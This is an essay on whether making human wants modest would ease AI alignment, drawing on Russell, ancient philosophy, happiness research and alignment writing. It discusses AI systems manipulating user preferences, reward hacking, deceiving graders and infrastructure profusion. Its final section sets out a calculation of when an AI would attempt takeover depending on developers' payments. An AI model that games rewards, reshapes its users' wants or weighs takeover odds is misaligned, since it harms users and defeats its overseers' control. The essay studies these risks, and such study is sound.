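# Changing human preferences to make AI alignment easier: modest wants, the ethics of shaping people, and education

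## Two ways to bring wants and outcomes together

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people they serve want, or what is good for those people. Nearly all of this work takes people's wants as given and tries to make machines fit them. A less familiar idea is that alignment might be easier if people's wants changed too, becoming modest and easy to satisfy. This idea relates to computer science researchers' worries about machines that alter their users, and to a much older argument in philosophy over whether it is better to get more or to want less.

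### What alignment aims at

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to build a goal into a machine so that it reliably acts on it. In a well-known technical failure, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. The normative part is which goal to build in. Gabriel distinguishes several targets that people often confuse: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, their interests, and their values. These can easily conflict. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, but it was not what he wanted. Smoking another cigarette satisfies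 a smoker's revealed preference but harms their interests.

Much of the field frames alignment in terms of preferences. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and a want is a preference that something be the case. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a future life they might lead. They could then say which life they prefer, or that they have no preference. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person cares about, including other people and the far future.

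A preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person prefers it to be, whatever the person feels. This differs from the everyday sense of "satisfaction", which suggests a feeling. If a mother wants her son abroad to be safe, her want is satisfied if he is safe, even if she lies awake worrying. A pill that calmed her while he was in danger would change her mood, but it would neither satisfy her want nor change it.

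Scholars disagree about whether alignment should aim at preferences at all. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, grants that preference maximisation has considerable influence in AI ethics but thinks it is open to serious objections. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the approach "preferentist" and reject it. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a bare ranking of preferences leaves out most of what matters about them. They would rather hold an AI assistant to the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by stakeholders.

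Whether changing people's wants helps with alignment depends on what alignment means. If it means satisfying preferences, then making those preferences easier to satisfy counts as progress. If it means acting for someone's good, or fulfilling a role, then changing what the person wants may leave the machine no closer to being aligned.

### Russell's three principles

The standard picture of alignment as preference satisfaction is the one in Russell's book. He offers three principles as a guide for people who design AI systems:

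1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The safety argument depends mostly on the second principle. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to heed human protest, because it judges that it already has the best plan. If the machine is uncertain, it can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is about to do something the person does not want, so letting the person press the switch serves its objective.

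The third principle needs some model of how choices relate to preferences, because people make mistakes. The usual one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, is Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where U is a utility function, a score for how much the person prefers each outcome, E[U(c)] is the score to expect from choosing c, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At β = 0 choices are random. As β grows they approach perfect consistency. If one of two options scores a single point higher than the other, a person with β = 1 takes it about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95 per cent. The machine runs the formula backwards, from observed choices to a best estimate of U.

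Here U belongs to the human, and the machine's job is to find it and serve it. Preferences are the fixed target in this sense, but Russell expects them to shift over generations, as they have since Romans enjoyed gladiator fights, and wants machines to follow the current preferences of living people. He rejects the idea that AI researchers should decide what people ought to prefer. Seven years later, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, still describe most approaches as treating preferences as fixed targets to infer and optimise. They think this is a mistake, since people form many of their preferences while dealing with the machines.

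### The other end of the gap

A man who lives in an inland flat but wants a house by the sea can move, or he can come to like the flat. Either change closes the gap between what he wants and what he has.

Engineers almost always change the outcome to fit the want. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), gives an example in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. A gun swings sluggishly on a cold day because its grease has frozen. A feedback element measures how far the gun lags behind its ordered position and uses the difference to give it an extra push. The gun moves until it reaches that position, and the order stays the same throughout.

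Meeting people's wants by improving outcomes alone can require a great deal of economic growth. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) estimates how much world output would have to rise to give everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in a developed country. He sets that standard, a little arbitrarily, at the eighty-eighth percentile in the United States. Output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He believes that general-purpose AI could in principle achieve this, politics aside, though he expects land and human attention to become relatively more expensive. If people everywhere had a humbler idea of what is respectable, less output would be needed, and some of the competition for land might ease too.

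Let W be the set of outcomes that would satisfy a want, and let x be the outcome that comes about. Ordinary alignment keeps W fixed and steers x into it, while the reverse proposal changes W until it includes an outcome that is easy to achieve.

The proposal combines a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that AI alignment would be easier if people's wants were modest. The recommendation is that people's wants should therefore become more modest, and that someone should help bring this about. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, because making alignment easier may not justify changing what people want.

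The proposal concerns real changes of preference, which Russell distinguishes from updates. An update happens when someone learns more about preferences they already had, such as when a person who has always liked the idea of sailing tries it and finds it dull. A change is a process that gives no evidence about existing preferences. Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery. Updates need no special proposal because a machine that learns from people's behaviour can already detect them. If the man in the flat discovers that he never much cared for the sea, the machine can learn this the same way it learns his other preferences.

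### Modest wants and simple wants

"Modest and easily satisfied" can mean two things, and the case for the proposal depends on distinguishing them. A want is modest if at least one outcome in W takes few resources to bring about, and it is simple if a short rule can fully specify which outcomes belong to W.

A quiet life among friends is a modest want. It requires a place to live, enough to eat, some free time and a few other people who also have free time. But it is far from simple. The friends have to be there because they like you, not because they are paid to be pleasant. They have to be these people, with this shared past, and probably couldn't be replaced by others who score as well on a questionnaire. The life has to be quiet without being lonely. Few people could say in advance which quarrels belong in such a life and which would ruin it. A machine with a short description of this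 want and a generous budget could get it badly wrong.

Wants that are short to state but take vast resources to satisfy are just as easy to find. Russell, discussing conflicting preferences, remarks that we can't all be Emperor of the Universe. Satisfying that four-word want would take about all the resources there are.

Both of the failures described earlier came from describing the goal badly, since Midas had plenty of gold and the CoastRunners agent had plenty of points. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm drew on moral philosophy and on the psychology and neuroscience of motivation to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify, which they treated as a central obstacle to safe AI. Wants that are easier to satisfy do not reduce that obstacle unless they are also easier to describe. Anyone who says that modest wants would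 make alignment easier therefore needs to explain which difficulty they would ease.

### Who does the changing

The proposal also seems very different depending on who decides the direction of the change, which matters more than the tool used. A person who takes an appetite suppressant because they are tired of craving food is changing themselves, while a government that put the same drug in the water supply would be changing other people.

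In the mildest version, people change themselves. They practise wanting less, or seek experiences that may alter what they care about. Education and ordinary prudence belong here at least in part. Russell raises a puzzle about even this version. If Harriet prefers A to B, why would she ever choose an experience that she knows will make her prefer B to A? She would then choose B, which she does not want now. Part of his answer is that many people who say they want to change a preference already have the new one. Someone who wishes they wanted less cake already prefers a future with less cake in it, and lacks only the ability to act on that preference. This answer works fairly well for cake, but it seems less convincing for someone who is wholehearted about their large ambitions and hears that smaller ones would be more convenient.

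In another version, called preference engineering, people deliberately change what others want, by any means from persuasion to drugs or genes. Milder forms are routine. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education, and to public health campaigns that treat the desire to smoke as legitimate to change. Russell gives a darker example, in which culture and propaganda shape people's preferences to make them comply more readily with whoever already holds power. Both examples work the same way, and a population with modest wants would be convenient for a negligent government as well as a kind one.

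In the remaining version, the AI system changes people's preferences, either because its designers intended it to or because changing the user turns out to be an effective way to score well on its objective. Some influence is unavoidable because, as Russell observes, machines modify human experience and therefore human preferences. The open question is whether a system pushes people toward particular wants because those wants are easier to satisfy.

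### Advocates, suggestions and fears

People have defended wanting less since antiquity, but as advice about how to live. Nobody seems to have published a sustained defence of making people's wants more modest in order to align AI. The alignment literature mentions the idea in passing, mostly as something to prevent.

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that an intelligent machine might deliberately set out to modify human preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists preventing this among the open problems for his own approach. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that existing techniques may reward such influence even if nobody asked for it. A workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, adds that some changes of value are legitimate,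 and that an AI system can do wrong by blocking those as well as by causing illegitimate ones.

The nearest thing to advocacy of changing human preferences is a short passage on altruism in Russell's book. In his model, Alice's overall utility is her own well-being plus C times Bob's well-being, where C is how much she cares about him. If C is positive, she gains when he does, and if C is negative, she gains when he suffers. Russell considers social and educational reforms that would raise people's altruism and reduce their sadism, pride and envy, perhaps with help from machines. He calls the prospect tempting but urges "extreme caution" about preference engineering on a global scale.

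When Alice and Bob each want the other to do badly, no outcome pleases both. Raising C above zero for each of them would remove that conflict and make a machine's work easier in this respect. It would not make anyone's wants modest, because a person who cares intensely about eight billion others wants an enormous amount.

Kanwal and Tran go further than Russell in treating preference change as part of alignment. They would have designers govern how AI systems influence what people come to want. Under their conditions, a person's values should develop in a way that is coherent, grounded in fact and protected from manipulation. This change should also leave the person more capable, and the person should endorse it on reflection. These conditions don't require modesty, so a person could meet all of them while coming to want much more than before.

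In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener wrote that people had changed their surroundings so deeply that "we must now modify ourselves" to go on living in them. He was discussing dependence on technical progress and did not mention wants or intelligent machines in that passage, though out of context the quotation could be mistaken for early support for changing human preferences to make alignment easier. The preceding sentence also makes it hard to read him as recommending modest wants, since it says that a New Hampshire farm can no more return to its self-contained state of 1800 than a person can grow taller by thinking about it. In a 1960 passage that Gabriel quotes, about machines that people cannot easily interrupt, Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire.

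## The case for wanting less

The philosophers and religious teachers who recommended wanting less thought that people whose desires exceed their means would usually do better to reduce their desires than to try to increase their means.

### Epicurus on getting rich

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that pleasure is the goal of life and that most people look for it in the wrong places. The Roman philosopher Seneca, in *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, reports Epicurus's advice to Idomeneus on how to make Pythocles rich: "do not add to his store of money ...". In another ancient version, which appears in the classics blog post *Epicurus fragment 135 Usener* (Laudator Temporis Acti, 2014), someone asks Epicurus how to become rich, and he recommends cutting away most of one's wants.

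Epicurus's *Letter to Menoeceus* sorts desires into three kinds to help people decide which to give up. Some are natural and necessary for happiness, freedom from bodily discomfort or survival. Some are natural but unnecessary. The rest are groundless, or "empty" in other translations. An ancient note on this classification describes a thirsty person's desire for a drink as necessary, a desire for expensive food as merely natural, and a desire for crowns and public statues as empty. His *Principal Doctrines* adds that a desire is unnecessary if leaving it unmet causes no pain, and that such a desire is easy to lose once its object turns out to be harmful or hard to get.

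Necessary desires can also be fully satisfied. Epicurus thinks that once food has removed the pain of hunger, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase. Empty desires have no such limit, so someone who wants to be richer than they are now will still want that after every pay rise.

He argues that nature requires little, and that what it requires is easy to get. Getting it removes pain, and right understanding removes fear. Happiness is freedom from both, so nearly anyone can be happy with little if they lose the desires that have no limit. The most doubtful step is the claim about happiness. A reader who thinks that knowledge or achievement matters for its own sake will deny that a life is complete once pain and fear have gone, and will think some wants worth keeping even though they are hard to satisfy.

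Epicurus thought people could lose an empty desire by correcting the belief behind it. Some people seek fame, he writes, because they think it will make them safe from others. If it does, they have what they wanted, but if it doesn't, a quiet life out of public view would have served them better. In Russell's terms, giving up on fame for this reason is mostly an update rather than a change of preference, because the person wanted safety all along and has learned something about how to get it. Much of the apparent ancient support for changing people's wants is of this kind.

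Epicurus valued being able to manage on little when necessary, but he didn't tell people to consume as little as possible. He thought that those who need luxury least enjoy it most. His modest life was still not easy to describe, since he ranked friendship above every other means to lifelong happiness.

### Wanting what one controls, and ending craving

Events can frustrate even a modest want. Bread is usually cheap, but not in a famine. The Stoics, a rival school, therefore asked whether a thing is in one's power, not how much it costs. Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy in the Roman Empire, opens his *Handbook* by separating what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputations. His rule is to want only what is up to us. A storm can stop a traveller from arriving on time, but a traveller who wants only to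 travel sensibly and take delays well can still do so. Epictetus also advises people to wish for events to happen as they do happen, which is a direct instruction to fit the want to the outcome.

Seneca, a Stoic, argues against trying to satisfy desires by indulging them. He tells his friend Lucilius, a busy official, that he will always crave something more, because each desire begins where the last one ends. Epicurus had advised making Pythocles rich by reducing his desires rather than by giving him more money, and Seneca extends this advice to honours, pleasures and length of life. He accepts wealth if its owner could live happily without it, and he recommends practising poverty for a few days now and then.

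The Buddha gives a more radical diagnosis in his first discourse, the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta* (translated on Access to Insight). He counts not getting what one wants as suffering, along with sickness, ageing and death, and traces suffering to craving for sensual pleasures, for existence and for non-existence. He teaches that suffering ends when craving ends completely, and that the way to end craving is the eightfold path, a training that includes right view, right action and right concentration.

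Modest wants would not be enough to end craving, since a person can crave something as simple as a nightly bowl of rice. Hardship is not the remedy either, because the Buddha rejects self-torment as firmly as indulgence. His path also calls for right intention and right effort, which suggests that someone can stop craving without giving up every aim.

### Rousseau's gap

In *Emile*, his 1762 book on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that unhappiness consists in the gap between what people desire and what they are able to do. A being whose powers equalled its desires would be perfectly happy. He recommends reducing our desires only until they match our powers, because if they fell any further, some of our abilities would lie idle and we would not enjoy the whole of our being. Increasing our powers doesn't reliably close the gap, because our desires may grow by more.

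Rousseau blames imagination for excessive desire. Imagination has no limits, unlike the real world, so people who can picture more will want more, and each gain helps them picture more still. Powerful AI would greatly increase what people can do, but if Rousseau is right, it could leave them less content unless their desires stayed the same. He also gives a reason to worry about wanting too little, since people who wanted almost nothing would have little use for their abilities. His support for modest wants is therefore more qualified than his remarks on diminishing desire suggest.

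### Producing much or desiring little

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins thought that whole societies had lived by wanting little. In *The Original Affluent Society*, he calls a society affluent if its people easily satisfy all their material wants, which they can do "either by producing much or desiring little". Modern economies try to produce much, but he argues that hunter-gatherers took the second route, which he calls the Zen road, and enjoyed plenty at a low standard of living.

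Much of his case rests on how little they worked. In 1948 an expedition to Arnhem Land in northern Australia recorded how people at two camps spent their days. The researchers observed nine adults at one camp for fourteen days and eight at the other for seven. On average the adults spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. In 1964 the anthropologist Richard Lee spent four weeks recording the work of a camp of 41 !Kung people at Dobe in Botswana. Each adult worker worked about two and a half six-hour days a week, or roughly 15 hours. That brought in 2,140 calories per person per day, more than the 1,975 Lee estimated they needed.

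Sahlins warns against drawing general conclusions from the Arnhem Land figures alone, because the study was short and metal tools may have raised output. The Dobe figure leaves out cooking and toolmaking, a bigger problem that he mentions only briefly. When Lee later added toolmaking and housework, the total rose to a little over 40 hours a week. The anthropologist David Kaplan's critique, *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, presents such revisions alongside evidence of hunger and high infant mortality. Even Lorna Marshall, the ethnographer who described the !Kung as having "a kind of material plenty", made an exception for food and water, of which they had barely enough.

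It still seems true, more narrowly, that these people had about as many tools, clothes and ornaments as they wanted. Sahlins's explanation is that people who move camp on foot have to carry what they own, so possessions soon become a burden. He insists that they had never developed the desire for more, so they were not holding back a natural greed.

If so, large material wants are not a fixed part of human nature. But this does little to help anyone hoping to produce modest wants in people who have houses and cupboards, because those people lack the circumstance that kept wants small. Marshall expected the !Kung to want more as they had more contact with Europeans.

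### Do wants rise with income?

Researchers have tested something close to Seneca's claim that each desire begins where the last one ends. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell coined "hedonic treadmill" for the idea that people drift back to a stable level of happiness after good or bad events, a process psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy, though still above the midpoint of the scale. The study was tiny and questioned people only after the event, so it cannot support the popular claim that people get used to everything.

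Larger studies have found that people adapt, but not completely. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener (2005) used a survey in which 3,608 German residents rated their satisfaction with life every year for seventeen years. About a quarter of the residents had ratings that shifted noticeably over that time, and 9 per cent had ratings that shifted a great deal. Other long-running surveys have found that disability and unemployment can lower people's well-being for years.

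The case for modest wants depends on the claim that getting more leads people to want more, and that their higher wants cancel the gain. A perfect hedonic treadmill, in which happiness always returned to the same level, would not support the case, because wanting less would then do no more lasting good than having more.

Economists have studied whether people's standards rise with their income by asking them what income they would call bad, sufficient or good. Bernard van Praag and colleagues, who developed the method in the 1970s, found that a household with 10 per cent more income named figures about 6 per cent higher. At that rate, a household whose income doubled would raise the figure it calls good by about half (2^0.6 is roughly 1.5), so rising standards would offset much of the gain but not all of it.

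In *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, Alois Stutzer (2004) used two Swiss data sets to compare people with similar incomes and circumstances who had different ideas of what income they needed. Those with higher aspirations were less satisfied with their lives. Aspirations rose with people's own incomes and with the average income in their community, so having richer neighbours seems to make people want more.

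Epicurus might have predicted that result, but it doesn't show that lowering someone's aspirations would make them more satisfied. Stutzer compared people who already had different aspirations; he didn't test the effect of lowering them. People who are unhappy for some other reason may also say they need a higher income.

Newer evidence suggests that having more does help. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players five to 22 years after the draw and compared people who had had the same chance of winning. Those who won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) found that among Americans, happiness keeps rising with income for most people and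 levels off only among the least happy. So wanting less is not the only way to become more satisfied. The evidence does support the weaker claim that what people want affects how much they benefit from their income.

People's satisfaction may depend on what they want as well as how much they want. Bruce Headey (2008) found that people who put career success, wealth and status first were slightly less satisfied with life, while those who put family or helping others first were more satisfied. The goals associated with greater satisfaction are not all modest, since an altruist may want a great deal.

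### No neutral baseline

An obvious objection to making other people's wants more modest is that people's wants are their own business. A common reply is that parents, schools, employers and advertisers already shape what people want, so there is no untouched set of wants to protect. Doing nothing would leave that influence with them, and some of them profit when people want more. On this view, deliberately encouraging modest wants is no worse than what already happens.

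Sahlins supports the premise when he objects to describing hunters' wants as "restricted", because the word assumes that large wants are the natural starting point. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, and they argue that a focus on safety already involves values that developers rarely acknowledge. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but letting the same model help optimise a factory farm reflects a contestable view of which harms count.

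Everyone influences what other people want, so influence can't be wrong simply because it is influence, but some kinds may still be wrong. Every child picks up an accent from somebody, and this does not entitle a ministry to choose the accent. Advertisers compete with each other and with parents and priests who encourage different wants, and customers can usually tell that they are looking at an advertisement. A single programme to lower everyone's wants might have no competitors, and might work better if nobody noticed it.

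The argument also doesn't favour changing wants in any particular direction. A government that wanted its citizens to shop more could use it word for word. Someone who wants to encourage modest wants needs a separate reason for thinking them better. Epicurus and Rousseau offer such reasons, but both assume a natural baseline. Epicurus separates natural desires from those that come from mistaken opinion, and Rousseau thinks people are happier the closer they stay to their natural condition. Someone who denies that any wants are natural can't easily use those reasons.

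Economists had a version of this dispute around 1960. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* that if producers create the wants they satisfy, those wants cannot be an urgent reason to produce more. Friedrich Hayek replied that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including their wants for music and literature, and that this does not make them unimportant. Hayek's reply seems right as far as it goes, because a want's origin does not settle whether it is worth having.

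The no-neutral-baseline argument therefore shows that shaping is common and defeats the objection that people's wants are untouched by it. It also gives anyone who tolerates advertisements for large cars some reason not to ban a poster recommending small ones. But it does not justify deliberate shaping in general. If the trouble is that advertisers inflate people's wants, a government could restrict advertising without running a campaign of its own. Laukkonen and colleagues do not treat hidden values as a justification either. They accept guidance that users have authorised to help them act on their own higher-order goals, but object when someone else sets or enforces those goals.

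### Reforming oneself and reforming Pythocles

Most of the older authors were advising individuals, not planners or rulers who might like their subjects to want little. Epicurus tells Menoeceus to practice these teachings day and night, both alone and with a like-minded companion. Seneca writes to a friend who is free to ignore him. The Buddha's first audience was five monks who had already left household life. Their methods also depend on the learner understanding something. A drug that removed the desire for fame would not change the belief that fame brings safety, which is what Epicurus thought needed correcting. Sahlins describes modest wants that nobody designed.

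The advice about Pythocles is a partial exception, because Epicurus gave it to a powerful man, Idomeneus, about somebody else's desires. Seneca doesn't report how Idomeneus was supposed to carry it out, but Epicurus most likely meant persuasion, given how he treats desires elsewhere.

Rousseau is a much clearer exception. Emile's tutor lets the boy do only what he wants and believe he is his own master, but controls his surroundings so that he wants only what the tutor has planned. Emile is a child and doesn't know this is happening.

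## Would modest wants make alignment easier?

Epicurus and Rousseau recommended modest wants because they thought people would live better with them. Even if they were right, modest wants might not help anyone build a safe AI system. If modest wants would help, it is probably by leaving engineers less to specify, leaving people less to fight over, or removing reasons to gamble and to push machines to extremes.

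### Less to specify

There is a mathematical reason to think that alignment gets harder as objectives multiply. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models people and AI systems exchanging messages about M objectives, each of which scores the possible states of some task between 0 and 1. They agree once their expected scores on every objective lie within a margin ε of each other, with at most a small probability δ of failure. N agents, counting people and machines together, can get there after a number of messages that grows no faster than

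MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. Halving M halves the left-hand term and divides the right-hand one by eight. The formula is optimistic, since it assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi finds that limited computing power and noisy messages add exponential slowdowns.

The formula has no term for how much people want, so this gain comes from simple wants. Modest wants bring it only when a person stops wanting something altogether. If a woman stops caring about fame, nobody has to explain fame to her AI assistant, but if she just becomes content with a smaller house, the assistant has as much to learn about houses as before. Modesty might also shrink D, because an assistant that only has to run a household can ignore most of what happens on the world's stock markets.

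### Less to fight over

Suppose ten people share a hundred hectares of land. If none of them has any use for more than five hectares, a machine can satisfy everyone with half the land, and the question of whose wants count for more may never come up. If each wants as much as possible, giving a hectare to one person means denying it to someone else, so somebody has to tell the machine whose wants count for more. Engineers can't settle that by making the machine more reliable.

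Modest wants would ease disputes over quantity, but not disputes over rank or over things that exist only once. Being the best cook in the village takes few resources, but two people can't both be the best. Two sisters may both want their mother's ring.

### Less reason to gamble

A preference is satiable if, past some amount, having more does not satisfy it any further. Ann's preference for some resource is not satiable, because she values x units at x. Ben's is satiable, because he values x units at min(x, 1), so having more is better for him only until he has one unit.

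Ann and Ben can each choose between 2 units for sure and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 units. For Ann, the gamble is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the safe offer is worth 2, so she gambles. For Ben, the gamble is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the safe offer is worth 1, so he takes the safe offer. Raising the prize to a million units would make the gamble worth a thousand times as much to Ann but wouldn't change its value to Ben.

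If the gamble is a reckless AI project that will probably fail but might make its backers fabulously rich, Ann has a reason to back it that Ben lacks. The difference also affects the machines that serve them. Ann's machine can always do better by finding another unit, so once it has used up the ordinary plans, it has a reason to try stranger and stranger ones. Ben's machine can choose among many equally good plans, including dull ones that people have tried before.

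But Ben is cautious only when he can get enough safely. Offered a choice between a tenth of a unit for sure and a 20 per cent chance of a whole one, he gambles, because the gamble yields 0.2 units on average. People with modest wants who are still poor may likewise have good reason to take risks. So this gain depends on people having the modest things they want, or being able to get them reliably.

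### A machine that never stops checking

Even if a person wants only a modest amount, an AI working for them may not stop once it has provided that amount. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), which summarizes a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes his example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the AI has apparently made them, it can still become a little more certain that there are ten, perhaps by counting again or building better instruments. Because it has no other goal, it will choose even a tiny gain in certainty over stopping. Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning most of the available resources into equipment, leaving people worse off.

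A machine that maximises the expected value of min(x, 1) has the same problem. Once Ben seems to have his unit, the machine can do better only by raising the probability that he really has it and will keep it. Another storehouse or guard would help a little. The machine's objective is therefore never fully satisfied, even though Ben wants no more than one unit.

A defender of modest wants can answer that they make this problem easy to fix. Suppose that Ben's chance of going without starts at 1 and halves with every unit the machine spends to secure his share. The first unit improves his chance of getting his share by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and the tenth by slightly less than 0.001. If the machine also counts each unit it spends as a loss of 0.001, because other people might have used it, it stops after nine. The same penalty would never stop a machine working for Ann, who gains a full point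 from every further unit she receives.

Deadlines can help too, because, as Grace notes, short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. A machine whose only task is to serve dinner by seven gains nothing from what it builds after that. Others doubt the thesis behind Bostrom's example, that machines with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to conclude that we should not think a machine with randomly selected desires more likely than not to make choices that promote acquiring resources. This is only mildly reassuring about Ben's machine, because nobody picked its goal at random, and extra resources usually help a machine maximise the probability of something.

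The charge and the deadline are both changes to the machine. Even if Ben wanted very little, a machine with no charge for the resources it used could still harm him. The charge also has to cover everything the machine might damage, so someone has to say what that includes.

### What a modest want leaves unsaid

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagines a person in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so they scan in their mother's photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If they rule out explosions, she falls from a window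 and breaks her neck.

Wanting one person moved a short distance is about as modest as a want can be, but it is hard to specify because it depends on so much else the child cares about, such as the mother's health and state of mind, the lives of any rescuers and even the family dog. Yudkowsky writes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A quiet life among friends depends on at least as many unstated conditions, and giving up the wish for a yacht does not remove any of them.

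In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky explained that the argument is about what a powerful AI would need to value, not what it could understand. Today's language models can easily recognize that nobody wants their mother rescued by an explosion, but a system might understand this and still not act on it.

The best defense of the proposal is that people with modest wants can often manage with weak tools, so they have less reason to build or use a machine that makes every omission from a wish dangerous. A firefighter with a ladder has few ways to go catastrophically wrong, whereas the Outcome Pump can bring about almost anything that physics allows. Yudkowsky puts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent in a separate class from those for which no wish is safe. Modest wants would not make a very powerful AI any easier to align, but they might make people less eager to have one.

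How much modest wants would help with alignment depends on what a modest life includes. Ben may want only a small house and good health, and then get a cancer that no doctor can cure. His want for good health is still ordinary, but satisfying it may now take the most capable AI anyone can build.

### Humans who serve ants

Ants make a good test case because their wants seem modest and simple. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and write memoirs about it. The ants stand for us and the humans for a superintelligent AI. Conitzer mainly worries that we might lack the concepts to instruct such an AI sensibly, but four of his seven memoirs also bear on whether wanting little would help.

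In Memoir 1, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They do these jobs well and learn nothing that the jobs don't require. When a disease starts killing large numbers of ants, the humans carry on with their work while colonies collapse. The humans do everything on the ants' short list, but the list is short partly because no ant could have thought of adding infectious disease.

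The humans in Memoir 2 have more freedom, but their reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for them, is badly chosen. It gives them satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. They cover a large part of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside the colonies and spear them at once, though the anteaters sometimes eat some ants first. The farms spread because the humans' appetite for satisfaction has no limit, even though the ants never want anything extravagant.

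The ants fare better in Memoir 6. Anthills are sacred, so the humans may not move or alter them, but they may otherwise intervene as they see fit. They fill Mars with laboratories and start expanding through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. This is the paperclip problem with a happier outcome for those being served, since satisfying a want that needs only one small planet ends up using the resources of many. Conitzer thinks some people might find this acceptable. He also wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets themselves, even in slightly different anthills.

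In Memoir 7, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that certain ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at accelerated speed. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such an offer would no longer be the same kind of creature. The ants' wants are simple only if the humans take them at face value, because there is no obvious place to stop once the humans ask what the ants would want on reflection.

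The proposal would change what people want without making them less intelligent. People with modest wants would still be much cleverer than ants. They could understand infection, ask for protection against diseases they had never heard of, and object to an anteater farm when they saw one. This is a fairly good reply to Memoir 1, but it answers Memoir 2 only if people can understand what the AI is doing, and Conitzer worries that a superintelligent AI would have options we couldn't understand.

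Conitzer allows that some of his scenarios may not be so bad and that "maybe we can settle for that", even though the ants miss most of what the universe offers. He asks only that people who would settle acknowledge what they are giving up. Anyone who recommends modest wants is recommending that we settle, and something like Memoir 6 may be the best result they could expect from a superintelligent AI.

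### Making the machine easier to satisfy

Conitzer's humans are trying to serve the ants, but AI systems can acquire goals that nobody intended, and changing what people want does nothing about those goals. An AI that cares about getting high scores from its graders can gain by deceiving them, however modest their wants are.

People with modest wants would need few resources, so an AI that cared about them even slightly might leave them what they need and take everything else. This advantage disappears if the AI doesn't care about them at all. A more promising approach is to give the AI modest wants instead.

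*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that if an AI has unintended wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a want for a high score, developers should consider satisfying them for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. It compares such wants to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, even though almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

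Redwood Research suggests using a lottery to find the right payment. Developers look for a cheap reward that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If they find one and the AI has no other unintended wants, it should try to take over only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability that the developers will keep paying. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that they will, it needs about an 89 per cent chance of success. If it is only 50 per cent sure, a little under 50 per cent is enough. The developers therefore need a reputation for keeping promises.

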